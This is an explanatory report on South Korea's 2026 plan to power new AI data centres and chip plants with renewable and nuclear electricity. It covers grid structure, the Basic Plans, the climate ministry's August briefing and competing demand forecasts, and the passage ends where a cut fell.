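# South Korea's 2026 plan to power its AI buildout with clean energy

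## South Korea's electricity system and the terms used

On 4 August 2026 South Korea's Ministry of Climate, Energy and Environment (the climate ministry) presented its work plan for the second half of the year to President Lee Jae Myung. Much of this presentation (the August briefing) dealt with how to supply new AI data centres and chip plants with water and with electricity from renewables and nuclear reactors. The government had announced these facilities in June under three investment programmes (the "mega-projects"). Two cover chip plants and data centres, and the third covers physical AI, meaning robots and other machines that AI controls.

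Fossil fuels still generate more than half of the country's electricity. No power line connects South Korea with a neighbour, and one state-controlled company sells nearly all the power that homes and businesses use. These facts limit what the ministry can promise, as does the difference between power and energy, which is easy to overlook when announcements give figures in gigawatts, a unit of power.

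### Power and energy

A gigawatt (GW) is a unit of power, the rate at which a plant produces electricity or a user draws it at a given moment. A terawatt-hour (TWh) is a unit of energy, the total produced or used over a period. One terawatt-hour is 1,000 gigawatt-hours, so a plant producing a constant 1 GW for all 8,760 hours of a year generates 8.76 TWh.

Few power plants or electricity users run at full power all year. A plant's capacity factor is the energy it produces in a year divided by what it would produce at full power throughout. A user's load factor is the energy it consumes in a year divided by what it would consume if its demand stayed at its peak throughout.

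A 1 GW solar farm with a capacity factor of 17% produces about 1.5 TWh a year. A data centre with a peak demand of 1 GW and a load factor of 75% uses about 6.6 TWh. Matching the data centre's annual consumption therefore takes about 4.4 GW of panels, without accounting for the lack of solar power at night. Both percentages follow from estimates by Park Wooyoung of the Korea Energy Economics Institute, reported in Asia Business Daily's *Power Demand Surges by 38GW for AI and Semiconductors*. Park's renewable figure covers solar and wind together, so the capacity factor for solar alone is probably slightly lower.

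South Korea's roughly 26 GW of nuclear capacity produced 188.8 TWh in 2024, a capacity factor of about 83%. Based on Park's figures for renewables, each gigawatt of nuclear capacity produced nearly five times as much electricity as a gigawatt of renewable capacity. A combined total in gigawatts is therefore a poor guide to how much electricity the two will supply.

### An isolated grid with one dominant company

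South Korea generated 596 TWh of electricity in 2025, according to Asia Business Daily. That is an average of 68 GW. Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026) reports that the world's data centres could use about 1,000 TWh a year by 2030 under the stated-policies scenario in the International Energy Agency's latest *World Energy Outlook*. That would be 1.7 times South Korea's 2025 output.

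Nuclear reactors generated 31.1% of South Korea's electricity from January to November 2025, coal 29.0%, gas 27.3% and renewables 10.6%. These provisional figures are the most recent official breakdown and come from the U.S. Commerce Department's *South Korea Country Commercial Guide*, which draws on Korean government statistics. In 2024, nuclear power became the largest single source for the first time in 18 years. The renewable share has grown but is still the lowest among the member countries of the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body that reviews its members' energy policies. In *Korea 2025* (2025), the IEA attributes this partly to scarce land, extensive forest and dense population, and partly to local opposition that delays projects.

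The same review describes the country as an "energy island". Supply and demand on a power grid have to balance at every moment, and most countries of South Korea's size get some help from their neighbours. A German grid operator short of power on a windless evening, for example, can import it from France. South Korea has no such connections, so it has to cover a shortfall with its own spare plants, storage or cuts in consumption. The IEA's *Korea Electricity Security Policy* describes an emergency manual with four levels of alert, under which the authorities can order users to reduce demand or disconnect some of them. South Korea also can't export surplus solar output at midday. It does import fuel, and imports account for 93% of its primary energy, according to Shin (2026), *Korea's Electric Power Policy and Grid Modernization*, a slide presentation by a climate ministry official.

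Korea Electric Power Corporation (KEPCO), which is majority-owned by the government, is the central company in South Korea's electricity system. It was the country's only electric utility from 1961 to 2001, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in South Korea*. Independent producers now compete in generation with six KEPCO subsidiaries, one of which, Korea Hydro & Nuclear Power, runs the country's nuclear reactors. KEPCO still has a near-monopoly on transmission, distribution and sales, according to Global Transmission, an industry information service. KEPCO owns the lines, but a separate body, the Korea Power Exchange, operates the system and runs the wholesale market.

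KEPCO sold 549.4 TWh in 2025, according to Equibles' *Earnings Call Transcript* of the company's annual results call. That is about 92% of national generation. Most of the rest is used by the power stations themselves, lost as heat in the wires, or generated by companies for their own use. The developer of a large data centre must therefore get a grid connection from KEPCO and will usually buy its electricity there too. KEPCO's recurring debts make this dependence more of a problem. The National Assembly loosened KEPCO's control of the grid on 20 August 2026 by passing three laws that allow private firms into national grid projects, according to Jeong Jong-o's (2026) iNews24 article, *The Lee Jae Myung Government's Basic Plan*.

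### How the government plans supply

The government decides what to build through the Basic Plan for Electricity Supply and Demand, a 15-year plan that it revises every two years. *The Bare Face of the Basic Plan*, a newspaper column by Kim Seung-hwan (2026), describes it as a national blueprint for when, where and how much generating and transmission capacity to build. The plan is based on a demand forecast. Planners estimate the highest demand the system will have to meet, add a margin for breakdowns and errors, and subtract the capacity of plants they already expect to be running. New plants must supply the rest, which the planners divide among the available sources.

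A general committee of outside experts does much of this work with the responsible ministry, which was the trade ministry for the 11th plan and is the climate ministry for the 12th. Public discussions follow, and the ministry reports the result to the National Assembly. The Power Policy Review Committee, which is part of the ministry, approves the plan, so the Assembly does not vote on it. World Nuclear News' *Plans for two new reactors confirmed by South Korea* (2026) dates the draft of the 11th plan to May 2024, its presentation to the Assembly to 19 February 2025 and its approval to 21 February.

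The 11th plan covers 2024 to 2038 and remains in force. It projects that peak demand will reach 129.3 GW in 2038, more than 30% above the 2023 level. It includes two large new reactors and a small modular reactor (SMR), a much smaller type that manufacturers hope to build largely in factories. Batteries, pumped-storage hydropower and gas plants are to provide flexibility and back-up. The table compares the planned generation mix with recent output, using the figures that the U.S. Commerce Department reproduces.

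| Share of generation | 2024 | Jan–Nov 2025 (provisional) | 2030 target | 2038 target |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Nuclear | 31.7% | 31.1% | 31.8% | 35.2% |
| Coal | 28.1% | 29.0% | 17.2% | 10.1% |
| Gas | 28.1% | 27.3% | 25.1% | 10.5% |
| Renewables | 10.6% | 10.6% | 18.8% | 29.2% |
| Clean hydrogen and ammonia | 0.1% | 0.1% | 2.4% | 6.2% |
| Fuel cells, coal gasification and other sources | 2.0% | 1.8% | 4.7% | 8.7% |
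| Total generation (TWh) | 595.6 | 543.6 | 642.6 | 704.4 |

Between 2024 and 2038, renewable output more than triples, nuclear output grows by nearly a third, and coal and gas each fall by more than half. Total generation rises by only 109 TWh. The government approved these numbers 16 months before it announced the mega-projects, which is the main reason the 12th plan, covering 2026 to 2040, needs a different forecast.

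That forecast has already drawn criticism. Kim points out that the committee replaced its first projection for the 12th plan after only four months. Climate Media Hub, a group that Jeong quotes, complains that the ministry did not publish the model and data behind the April projection despite promising more openness, and that the added demand is based on information from the companies themselves. The complaint deserves attention because an overestimate can leave customers paying for plants and lines that nobody needs, while the shortfall from an underestimate is likely to be met by whatever can start quickly, usually gas. In August the government expected to settle its draft of the 12th plan in October, but the plan was still unfinished in early December.

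A Basic Plan can change after it is approved. The IEA observes that South Korea sets much of its climate and energy policy in non-binding plans, which leaves that policy vulnerable when the government changes. For example, after taking office in June 2025, Lee's government held public discussions and an opinion poll on the 11th plan's two large reactors before confirming them in January 2026.

### Why energy and environment share a ministry

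Until October 2025, the environment ministry oversaw national emissions targets, but the Ministry of Trade, Industry and Energy planned the power stations. The environment ministry therefore did not control much of what determined whether climate policy succeeded. Electricity and heat generation produced around half of energy-related greenhouse gas emissions in 2022, according to the IEA. Under the government's plan for 2030, the power sector is to cut its emissions by 46% from 2018 levels, and industry by 11%.

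Lee's government joined the two responsibilities in the climate ministry, which marked its first anniversary on 1 October 2026 (Lee Jun-hee, 2026, *Climate Ministry Steps on the Renewables Accelerator After One Year*, *Electronic Times*). The ministry, headed by Kim Sung-whan, took over electricity, the grid and the energy transition. It also inherited the environment ministry's responsibility for water, which is why one briefing covered both power and water for chip plants. The trade ministry, which was renamed, kept oil, gas, coal, minerals and nuclear exports. The science ministry still oversees nuclear research, and a separate commission regulates reactor safety.

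The IEA expects the merger to make climate and energy policy more coherent. Park Sang-deok of Seoul National University's nuclear policy centre opposed it from the day the ministry opened. In *Energy Policy That Is Good for Both the Environment and the Economy*, Park (2025) argued that when one minister both promotes energy and regulates its environmental effects, no outside body can judge a conflict between the two. Park also thought that separating nuclear exports from domestic nuclear policy would weaken South Korean bids abroad, and suspected that the reorganisation was meant to expand solar and wind at the expense of reactors.

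The suspicion about reactors looks weaker now that the minister has confirmed the two large units. The worry about oversight is stronger, and it does not depend on Park's view of nuclear power. The climate ministry also took over responsibility for the electricity regulator in October 2025. The IEA otherwise welcomes the merger but recommends that the regulator be independent.

### What counts as clean electricity

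The climate ministry counts nuclear power as "clean energy". "Renewable" is a narrower term that, in official statistics, covers solar, wind, hydro and tidal power, along with electricity from biomass and waste, which release carbon dioxide when burned. "Carbon-free" electricity comes from renewables or nuclear reactors. The official count also includes clean hydrogen and ammonia, which contribute little so far. By that count, 41.8% of generation from January to November 2025 was carbon-free, and reactors supplied three-quarters of that share. A company that has pledged to use only renewable electricity can therefore be far from its goal while buying power that the government considers clean.

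Saying that a data centre "runs on" carbon-free electricity is also ambiguous. In the loosest sense, it means that carbon-free supply equals the data centre's consumption over a year. The 1 GW data centre described earlier would meet this definition with 4.4 GW of solar parks. At noon on a clear day, the panels would produce several times what it needs. At midnight they would produce nothing, and the data centre would draw on whatever else was running, including coal and gas plants. Annual and hourly figures already differ widely on the South Korean grid. Shin reports that solar power's midday share passed 50% for the first time in 2026, while renewables supply about a tenth of the year's electricity.

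A stricter test requires carbon-free supply to cover consumption in every hour. Meeting it requires batteries or pumped storage to save solar power for the evening, reactors or other carbon-free plants that can run at night, or computing work that can be delayed until solar power is available. The test is much harder to meet on an isolated grid, which cannot import hydropower or wind power from other countries. The 11th plan's carbon-free targets, 53% in 2030 and 70.7% in 2038, are annual shares, so they do not show how close the country would come to meeting the hourly test.

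Even with hourly matching, a new data centre can increase the country's coal and gas generation. Suppose the data centre contracts for part of an existing reactor's output. It can claim carbon-free electricity in nearly every hour, but the reactor produces no more than before. The factories and households that used to receive that power need a replacement, and most of it comes from coal and gas because reactors and renewables generally already run whenever they can. To rule this out, some buyers and campaigners count only supply from newly built plants, which would not have existed without the new demand.

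The official carbon-free share can also rise at national scale without a fall in generation from other sources. If total generation rose from 596 to 700 TWh and the carbon-free share rose from 42% to 50%, the country would still generate about 350 TWh from other sources, slightly more than it does now.

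## The August 2026 briefing and what it commits to

The climate ministry gave the briefing at the state guest house of the Blue House, the presidential office in Seoul. Kim Ha-young (2026), in Newspim's *Climate Ministry to Expand Grid Ahead of Demand for AI Data Centres and Chips*, gives its title as *Major Work Plan for the Second Half of 2026*. The plan sets out what the ministry intends to do. It has no legal force of its own, so its measures depend on laws, budgets and the 12th Basic Plan.

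### The electrostate

The ministry presented its energy policy as a way to build an "electrostate", its term for a country that runs its industry, transport and buildings on carbon-free electricity and treats power supply as a strategic asset. Minister Kim Sung-whan said the country was confronting the AI revolution and the climate crisis at the same time (Jung, 2026, *Korea unveils plan to power AI boom entirely with clean energy*, Korea Times). Supplying the new data centres from coal and gas plants would worsen the climate crisis, so the ministry plans to address both with more carbon-free generation and a larger grid.

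The term "electro-state" predates the mega-projects. Kim presented a "decarbonized electro-state" to the Cabinet on 20 May, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Realizing a Decarbonized Electro-State*. The achievements Kim listed then were mostly about replacing fossil fuels: solar power, electric vehicles, batteries and the first overhaul of time-of-use electricity rates in 28 years. By August the emphasis had moved to industrial strategy. ZDNet Korea's *Power Decides Where Industry Locates* (Ryu, 2026) describes access to electricity as the factor that now determines where companies build, and reports a forecast that the government's large projects would add demand equal to nearly half of current generation.

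A utility normally builds a power line when a customer asks for one, but a government that treats electricity as a strategic asset may build the line first to attract industry. The customer can then connect sooner, but if no customer comes, somebody else has to pay for the line.

### The measures and how firm they are

The largest number in the briefing is 100 GW of renewable capacity, which the ministry wants to reach ahead of its 2030 schedule. The briefing doesn't give a new target year. In June, Kim spoke of passing 100 GW "during his term", according to The Asia Business Daily's *Minister Kim Sung-hwan*. If that refers to the government's term, which ends in June 2030, the target moves forward by only a few months.

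Much of the new capacity is to come from offshore wind, rooftop panels, and large solar farms on reclaimed land and in border regions. Asia Clean Energy Forum's *Policy Foundations for AI Enabled Clean Energy Transition* (2026) gives the offshore wind target as 10.5 GW in 2030, a thirtyfold increase from 0.35 GW, and 25 GW in 2035. Looser rules for border zones are planned for the second half of 2026, according to the same presentation.

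Nuclear power is to keep providing steady output while the government reviews SMRs and further reactors beyond the two large ones it confirmed in January. Kim said on 4 August that any additional reactors would go to public deliberation (Edaily's *Regional Electricity Rates to Take Shape This Month*). Six days later, Kim said on television that if renewables proved insufficient, experts would have to put the question of building more to the public, and that the decision belonged in the 12th Basic Plan (The Asia Business Daily's *Additional Nuclear Power Plant Construction Should Be Determined by Public Opinion*).

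The ministry also promised to build transmission lines ahead of demand, so that data centres and factories can connect immediately, and to add more batteries and pumped-storage hydropower. It would overhaul electricity prices and set up a dedicated regulator. It proposed linking existing water infrastructure, reusing more wastewater and developing other sources, including mobile desalination plants and underground dams that store groundwater.

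The ministry also wants low-carbon technology in steel, petrochemicals, refining, cement and semiconductors, and more electric vehicles and heat pumps. Many of these changes would increase electricity use. Blast furnaces, for example, use carbon from coal to remove oxygen from iron ore, which produces carbon dioxide. Using hydrogen instead produces water, but making hydrogen without fossil fuels takes a lot of electricity. A heat pump uses less energy than a gas boiler because it moves heat instead of generating it, but it still adds to electricity demand.

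Recycling is less directly connected to electricity supply. The ministry pledged to use more recycled material, recover critical minerals from waste and promote eco-design standards, which make products easier to repair or recycle. Recovered minerals would reduce the need for imports. Before August, the government had already extended producers' recycling obligations to all electrical and electronic goods and introduced free collection of discarded appliances.

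The table sorts the measures by their status at the time of the briefing. The government had set some of the dates in earlier plans.

| Measure | Status in August 2026 | What it still needed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 GW of renewables | Dated target: 2030 | Siting reforms, grid connections, annual budgets |
| Solar farms on reclaimed land and in border regions | Intention without a date | Changes to land-use rules |
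| Rooftop solar | Already under way | Annual budgets |
| Offshore wind | Dated target: 10.5 GW by 2030, 25 GW by 2035 | Sites, auctions, grid connections |
| Further reactors and SMRs | Under review | Public deliberation, 12th Basic Plan |
| Transmission lines ahead of demand | Intention without a date | Funding, routes, permits |
| Battery storage | Dated target: 2.3 GW by 2029 | 12th Basic Plan for later additions |
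| More pumped storage | Intention without a date | 12th Basic Plan |
| Regional industrial electricity rates | Already under way | A published draft, then a final decision |
| Dedicated regulator | Intention without a date | A law |
| Water for chip plants and data centres | Intention without a date | Budget, construction plans |
| Low-carbon heavy industry | Intention without a date | Funding, changes to climate law |
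| Electric vehicles and heat pumps | Dated target for vehicles: 40% of new ones electric or hydrogen by 2030; heat pumps already under way | Subsidies in the annual budget |
| Recycling, mineral recovery and eco-design | Partly under way | Further product and waste rules |

The government had set every dated target in the table before August. The vehicle target comes from a ministry work plan of 29 January, as The Asia Business Daily's *Key Tasks of the Climate and Energy Policy Office Work Plan* reported.

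### Laws, budgets and the 12th Basic Plan

The 12th Basic Plan has to settle how much nuclear, renewable and gas-fired generation the country will build. Two weeks after the briefing, Kim said the government would revise the demand forecast for chip plants and data centres before deciding the mix, The Asia Business Daily reported in *No Final Answer Yet for the 12th Basic Electricity Plan*. The government therefore promised to supply the mega-projects before it had decided which plants would power them.

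Several renewable measures need new or amended laws. Local governments set the minimum distance between solar panels and homes or roads, and these setback rules exclude much otherwise usable land. The ministry sought to set a national limit by amending the renewable energy law, according to the law firm Shin & Kim's *Climate Ministry Announces 2026 Major Work Plan* (2026). In May Kim had named setback reform as part of a legislative package, along with a scheme to share solar income with residents and a revision of the Renewable Portfolio Standard, which requires large generators to supply a certain share of their electricity from renewable sources.

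On 25 August, the ministry met Samsung Electronics, SK hynix, Google and ASML, a Dutch maker of chip-manufacturing equipment, and still presented the setback and portfolio reforms as future tasks (Hwang (2026), in iNews24's *Climate Ministry Discusses Renewable Procurement with Samsung, SK hynix, Google and ASML*). Offshore wind was further along, as a special act that lets the government select sites was due to take effect in March.

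Work on regional electricity rates moved fastest. On 26 August, the ministry published a draft that would cut industrial rates by up to 10% in Honam and in Yeongnam, the south-east, according to Money Today's *Electricity rates for industrial use in Yeongnam and Honam regions to drop* (2026). Kim had said in September 2025, shortly before the climate ministry's launch, that the existing Electricity Commission might become an independent regulator (The Asia Business Daily's *Ministry of Climate, Energy, and Environment to Take Over Nuclear Power Affairs*), but this was still a proposal in August 2026.

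The first indication of public money came on 1 September in the ministry's 2027 budget proposal. According to Choi (2026), in Newspim's *Climate Ministry Budget Rises 18% to 25.7 Trillion Won*, the proposal totals 25.7 trillion won, 18% more than in 2026, and includes 1.9 trillion won (about 7% of the total) for power and water for the three mega-projects. It also raises electric vehicle subsidies by 33%.

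### What was new in August

Most of the energy measures were already in the ministry's work plan of 17 December 2025, including 100 GW of renewables by 2030, solar power on reclaimed land, the 25 GW offshore wind target and the 2.3 GW of storage. The plan also proposed new transmission lines between regions and a study of regional electricity prices. The Asia Business Daily's *2026 Major Policy Plans Reported* describes AI as a tool for running the grid and forecasting floods. It does not mention data centres as a source of demand, and its water measures deal with algae, floods and droughts rather than supply for chip plants.

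Developers had been receiving grid connections in the order they applied, even if their projects were speculative or stalled. In the work plan of 1 February 2026, the ministry proposed to prioritize projects that the grid needed and to manage inactive applicants more strictly. Argus' *South Korea sets out 2026 energy transition plan* (2026) reported that the ministry also planned to reuse the connections of retiring coal plants, which saves time because the lines and substations are already there.

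The phrase "ahead of schedule" dates from the energy transition plan of 6 April, which the ministry drew up in response to the energy crisis that followed war in the Middle East. The plan brought the 100 GW target forward and aimed to raise the renewable share of generation above 20%, according to Say Hi Korean's *Government to Raise Renewables to 20% by 2030*. This was a modest increase, since the 11th Basic Plan already aimed for 18.8% in 2030. A separate renewable energy plan then set a goal of more than 30% by 2035 (The Asia Business Daily's *What Matters More Than the 100GW Renewable Energy Blueprint*), slightly above the share that the 11th plan foresaw for 2038.

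AI demand became central only with the mega-projects. On 29 June Kim promised power and water for the main chip clusters, along with regional electricity rates and a separate rate for data centres, according to Lee Han-eol's iNews24 article *Climate Minister Promises Timely Power and Water for South-Western Chip Plants* (2026). The August briefing added these promises to the ministry's existing programme. In December the ministry had justified grid expansion mainly by the need to absorb renewable power, but in August it wanted lines ready before the data centres and factories arrived.

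### Whether the supply would be "entirely" clean

The word "entirely" appears in the headline of Jung's article but not in Kim's statements there. Kim spoke of "a future where clean energy powers AI" and said the ministry would meet growing AI demand with decarbonised sources. At the June press conference, Kim described a system that reduces coal, keeps gas as a backup and uses both renewables and nuclear power. Backup gas plants run when other supply falls short, such as on a windless winter evening, and data centres use power at those hours too, so Kim's words do not support a claim of carbon-free supply in every hour.

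They better fit a national claim about annual totals, that carbon-free generation grows at least as fast as demand, so coal and gas plants produce no more than before. Kim came close to making this commitment in an interview with the *Electronic Times* on 11 September, published as *In the AI Era, Power Demand Could Nearly Triple* (Lee Jun-hee, 2026). "We eat food, but AI eats electricity," Kim said, adding that rising demand was no reason to run coal plants more or delay climate action. The article describes a plan to meet the growth without expanding coal or gas generation, by adding large amounts of renewable power, with nuclear power as a complement.

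This standard is in one respect stricter than judging a data centre by its own accounts, which can look clean even if national gas generation rises. The result is also easy to check, because official statistics will show whether coal and gas generation rises as the data centres open. It was about 306 TWh in the first eleven months of 2025.

Kim's clean supply includes nuclear power, so it may not meet companies' needs. Hwang notes that chip makers and data centres face demands to use 100% renewable electricity, a commitment known as RE100 that excludes nuclear power.

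Kim also said in the interview that demand could nearly triple once industry, transport and buildings electrify and AI chips, data centres and robots add their needs. A full tripling would raise annual generation from 596 TWh to about 1,790 TWh, two and a half times what the 11th plan projects for 2038. The mega-projects would add about 260 TWh of demand, according to a forecast from a forum on the 12th plan, reported by Asia Business Daily. Much of the remaining growth would have to come from vehicles, heating and factories that now burn fuel.

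If coal and gas generation stayed at its 2025 level, carbon-free generation would have to grow nearly sixfold, from about 250 TWh to more than 1,400 TWh. Kim described a possibility rather than a forecast for a particular year, so this calculation shows only the scale of the ambition. Kim said the 12th plan would quantify the mix of renewables and nuclear power and the cuts to coal and gas, but the plan had not done so by early December.

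### The October green transformation strategy

The industrial part of the August briefing got its own strategy, the Korean Green Transformation (K-GX), on 7 October. Under the January work plan, the strategy was due in the first half of the year, according to The Asia Business Daily. The government put the investment at 1 quadrillion won (about $747 billion) over the ten years to 2035, Joo (2026) reported in ZDNet Korea's *Government to Put 1,000 Trillion Won into Korean Green Transformation by 2035*.

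The strategy covers much more than power for AI, so the 1 quadrillion won can't be treated as the budget for the August briefing. *Korea to accelerate renewable energy expansion to 100GW by 2030* (Yi, 2026) lists hydrogen steelmaking, more efficient solar cells, solid-state batteries and other green manufacturing among its parts. The strategy also repeats the renewable target as "at least 100 gigawatts by 2030", although Edaily had reported the previous day that Kim again spoke of reaching it early.

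Yi describes the investment as "government-led", which leaves open how much of the money is public. The total averages 100 trillion won a year, nearly four times the climate ministry's entire proposed budget for 2027, which also has to pay for things like flood protection. Most of the money would therefore have to come from other ministries, state-owned companies and banks, or private firms. The 1.9 trillion won proposed for the mega-projects' power and water in 2027 is far smaller, but the government has assigned it to a specific purpose and year.

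## The AI data centres and chip plants that need the power

President Lee announced the mega-projects on 29 June 2026 at a public Blue House briefing attended by the heads of Samsung Electronics and SK Group. *Mega-project plan envisions Korea as 'super-gap' industrial power* (Theresia, 2026), an article from the presidential office, puts their combined cost at 1,558 trillion won, more than twice the government's annual budget. Companies would have to provide most of the money, and they have yet to build most of the facilities.

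### Chips, robots and data centres

Chip plants take the largest share. Samsung Electronics and SK hynix would each build two memory-chip factories ("fabs") in Honam, at a combined cost of 800 trillion won, according to *South Korea to pour 1,500 trillion won into non-capital regions* (Bae Moon-suk, 2026). Another 81 trillion won would go to plants in the central Chungcheong region that make high-bandwidth memory, the stacked chips that feed data to AI processors. The government also wants to finish existing projects sooner, especially the cluster at Yongin, south of Seoul, which it hopes to complete up to 12 years early.

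Kim Sung-whan promised 6.3 GW for the four Honam fabs, according to The Korea Times' *Gov't unveils power, infrastructure plans to back megaprojects*. That is nearly 1.6 GW per fab, slightly more than one large reactor produces.

The physical AI programme is less specific. Bae Moon-suk describes a robot factory and parts cluster at Saemangeum, reclaimed land on the west coast, with investment from Hyundai Motor Group and others. The government also wants industry to deploy more than 1,000 specialised robots a year. The main estimates of the mega-projects' electricity demand cover only chip plants and data centres.

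The data centres would come in two stages, with 8.4 GW by 2029 and another 10 GW by 2035. The presidential office's article confirms the 8.4 GW. Bizhankook, a business news site, cites the government's press release for both figures, and APP's *Science ministry vows quadrillion-won investment in AI data centers* reports that science minister Bae Kyung-hoon gave them at the briefing. The table's regional breakdown comes from Han (2026), *Pouring 1,000 trillion into the 'heart of AI'*.

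| Company | Region | Capacity | Target year |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| SK | Ulsan | 1 GW | 2029 |
| SK | Honam | 1 GW | 2029 |
| SK | Central region | 1 GW | 2029 |
| SK | Daegu and North Gyeongsang | 2 GW | 2029 |
| GS | Gangwon | 2.4 GW | 2029 |
| Naver | Sejong and elsewhere in the central region | 1 GW | 2029 |
| SK | Second stage | 10 GW | 2035 |

SK's chairman, Chey Tae-won, said the group would build 15 GW by 2035, which accounts for the whole second stage. The plan therefore depends heavily on one company's ability to raise money and find customers.

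South Korea had at least 325 data centres in 2024, with a combined capacity of just over 2 GW (Son, 2026, *Mega-Project Data Centres to Expand Ninefold by 2035?*). The first stage alone would add about four times that capacity.

### What is under way and what is only announced

SK is already building a data centre in Ulsan with Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud computing business. When Lee visited the site in June 2025, the partners planned to finish it in 2029 with 60,000 graphics processors, according to Asia Business Daily's *President Lee's First Industrial Strategy Step at Ulsan AI Data Center*. On the rough assumption that each processor needs 1.5 to 2 kilowatts, including its server and cooling, the site would draw about 0.1 GW. SK's June plan gives Ulsan about 1 GW, ten times as much.

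Amazon announced $4 billion for Ulsan in June 2025 and another large investment in South Korea that October (Smart City Korea, 2025). Few of the other projects have a known customer. The government and companies had announced about 20 GW of data centres, including those in the mega-projects, but an analysis described in *550 Trillion Won for AI Data Centres, but Where Are the Customers?* (Kim Seung-hwan, 2026) found specific confirmed demand for only about 12% of that capacity, or 2.4 GW.

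The companies also have not raised all the money. Bae Kyung-hoon said in June that the government would invest in the first stage (Yoon, 2026, *550 Trillion Won for AI Data Centres by 2029*). But *Government, SK, GS and Naver to Build AI Data Centres by Region* (Park Jong-jin, 2026) reports that the 550 trillion won is to come from the three companies' own funds and from outside investment they still have to attract. The total is about 65 trillion won per gigawatt.

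In July the science ministry set up an alliance with companies to coordinate the 18.4 GW of data centres (W.Media's *South Korea launches public-private AI data center alliance*, 2026). At the launch, Kwon Dae-young of the Financial Services Commission, the financial regulator, said that data centres of this size required unprecedented investment, according to Money Today (2026).

Chey said SK had already secured land and power for its first 5 GW. Samsung's chairman, Lee Jae-yong, was more cautious about the Honam fabs and called Gwangju, the region's largest city, a candidate site.

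Speaking for the government at the June briefing, Kim promised "more than 8 gigawatts" for data centres, roughly enough for the first stage but not the second. The Korea Times reported that the data centres' power would come from a mix of renewable, nuclear and fossil-fuel generation, depending on location.

### Park Wooyoung's estimate

At a public forum on the 12th Basic Plan on 20 August, Park Wooyoung of the Korea Energy Economics Institute estimated that the data centres will need 18.4 GW and 121 TWh a year by 2035, and that chip clusters will need 20 GW and 140 TWh a year by 2041. The combined new demand is 38.4 GW and about 260 TWh a year.

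At full power all year, 18.4 GW of data centres would use 161 TWh (18.4 × 8.76). Park's 121 TWh is 75% of that, which implies a load factor of 75%. The chip clusters would use 175 TWh at full power, so 140 TWh implies a load factor of 80%. Both load factors are high because data centres and fabs run day and night. As Ryu notes, they would raise demand at all hours, not just at the evening or summer peak.

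The total equals about 44% of the electricity South Korea generated in 2025. It also exceeds the roughly 150 TWh that Park expects from 100 GW of renewables. The data centres alone would use about an eighth of the 1,000 TWh that the IEA projects for data centres worldwide in 2030. South Korea accounts for less than 2% of the world economy, so a build-out on this scale makes sense only if foreign companies use much of the capacity.

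The estimate depends on how many data centres open and how intensively they run. The table varies both assumptions.

| Assumption | Data centres (TWh) | Chip clusters (TWh) | Total (TWh) | Share of 2025 generation |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Park's estimate | 121 | 140 | 261 | 44% |
| Companies build half the data centres | 61 | 140 | 201 | 34% |
| Data centres have a load factor of 50% | 81 | 140 | 221 | 37% |
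| Half the data centres, with a load factor of 50% | 40 | 140 | 180 | 30% |
| Only the 2.4 GW with confirmed demand | 16 | 140 | 156 | 26% |
| All data centres and chip clusters have a load factor of 50% | 81 | 88 | 168 | 28% |

Chip clusters account for more than half of the total, though most of the public argument concerns data centres. Even without new data centres, the chip clusters would need electricity equal to nearly a quarter of 2025 generation. Large reductions in demand would require chip makers to delay or cancel fabs as well.

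If companies build only half the data centres, the country needs fewer power stations and lines. If they build all of them but run them at half load on average, annual consumption falls, but the grid must still be able to deliver 18.4 GW when every site is busy.

A data centre's load factor depends partly on the kind of work it does. Training an AI model can keep processors busy for weeks, while use of a finished model rises and falls with its users' daily schedules. Kim Dong-hyo (2026) argues in *Warning over Phantom Power Demand from AI Data Centres and Chip Complexes* that forecasters need to account for this difference. More efficient chips add to the uncertainty. Choi In-seon of the energy company H Energy told Jeong that the assumptions about server consumption and efficiency matter more than the headline gigawatt figure.

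### Why the official figures differ

Between June and August, officials and the press gave several totals for the new demand. The totals differ mainly because they cover different facilities and dates.

| Date in 2026 | Figure | What it covers |
|---|---:|---|
| Late June | 24.7 GW | 18.4 GW of data centres and 6.3 GW for the four Honam fabs |
| 13 July | 30 GW | "Firm" demand, including the Yongin and Honam chip clusters |
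| 13 July | More than 50 GW | Firm and potential demand, plus electric transport and heating, by 2040 |
| 20 August | 38.4 GW | Park's estimate for data centres by 2035 and chip clusters by 2041 |
| 20 August | Up to 26.8 GW | Increase in the official forecast of 2040 peak demand since April |

*12th Basic Plan Enters Its Final Stretch* (Lee Han-eol, 2026) explains the 24.7 GW figure. Park's total is 13.7 GW higher because it includes chip clusters beyond the four Honam fabs, presumably mostly Yongin.

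With Park's load factors, the 24.7 GW would use about 165 TWh of the 260 TWh a year. The remaining chip clusters would use the other 95 TWh or so. Companies were planning some of those clusters before June, so calling all 260 TWh new demand from the mega-projects exaggerates the effect of the June announcement, although the country would still have to supply it.

NewsTomato's *50 GW Needed by 2040* (2026) reports that Kim gave the July figures at a meeting on public finances, but it does not break down the 30 GW. Park's 20 GW for chip clusters plus the first 8.4 GW of data centres comes close, at 28.4 GW. Adding the second stage brings the total to 38.4 GW, which would leave about 12 GW of the 50 GW for electric vehicles, heating and other uses. This breakdown is plausible, but the ministry may have used a different one. Calling the demand "firm" is generous if it includes fabs at a candidate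 site and data centres without known customers.

The official forecast instead measures peak demand on the whole national grid. On 20 August the committee drafting the 12th plan put it at 158.4 to 165.0 GW in 2040, according to Seoul Shinmun's *Mega-Projects Raise Power Demand by 60%* (2026). Lee Jun-hee's *Mega-Projects Send Power Demand Soaring* (2026) gives the increase since April as up to 26.8 GW, and Seoul Shinmun compared the increase with the output of 19 large reactors. The increase is much closer to the June total than to Park's 38.4 GW, probably because the April forecast already included much of Yongin's demand. Park's estimate also includes some chip demand that arrives only in 2041, a year after the plan ends.

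The committee expects electricity consumption of 847 to about 885 TWh in 2040, according to an editorial in the daily newspaper Segye Ilbo that used the forecast to argue for new reactors. KEPCO sold 549 TWh in 2025, so consumption would grow by more than half.

The figures may change again. On 26 October, Kim hinted to the National Assembly that the ministry would lower its power forecast for AI data centres. Song (2026), in *Climate Minister Hints at Smaller Power Forecast for AI Data Centres*, also reported that the ministry now expected to present the 12th plan between the end of the year and early 2027.

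### Whether the demand is real

Between August 2024 and June 2026, developers applied for grid impact assessments covering 67.4 GW of demand. These assessments test whether the grid can serve a large new user. Data centres accounted for 62.8 GW, more than three times the government's 18.4 GW target, according to Choi Ho (2026) in *Stop AI Data Centres from Squatting on Grid Capacity*.

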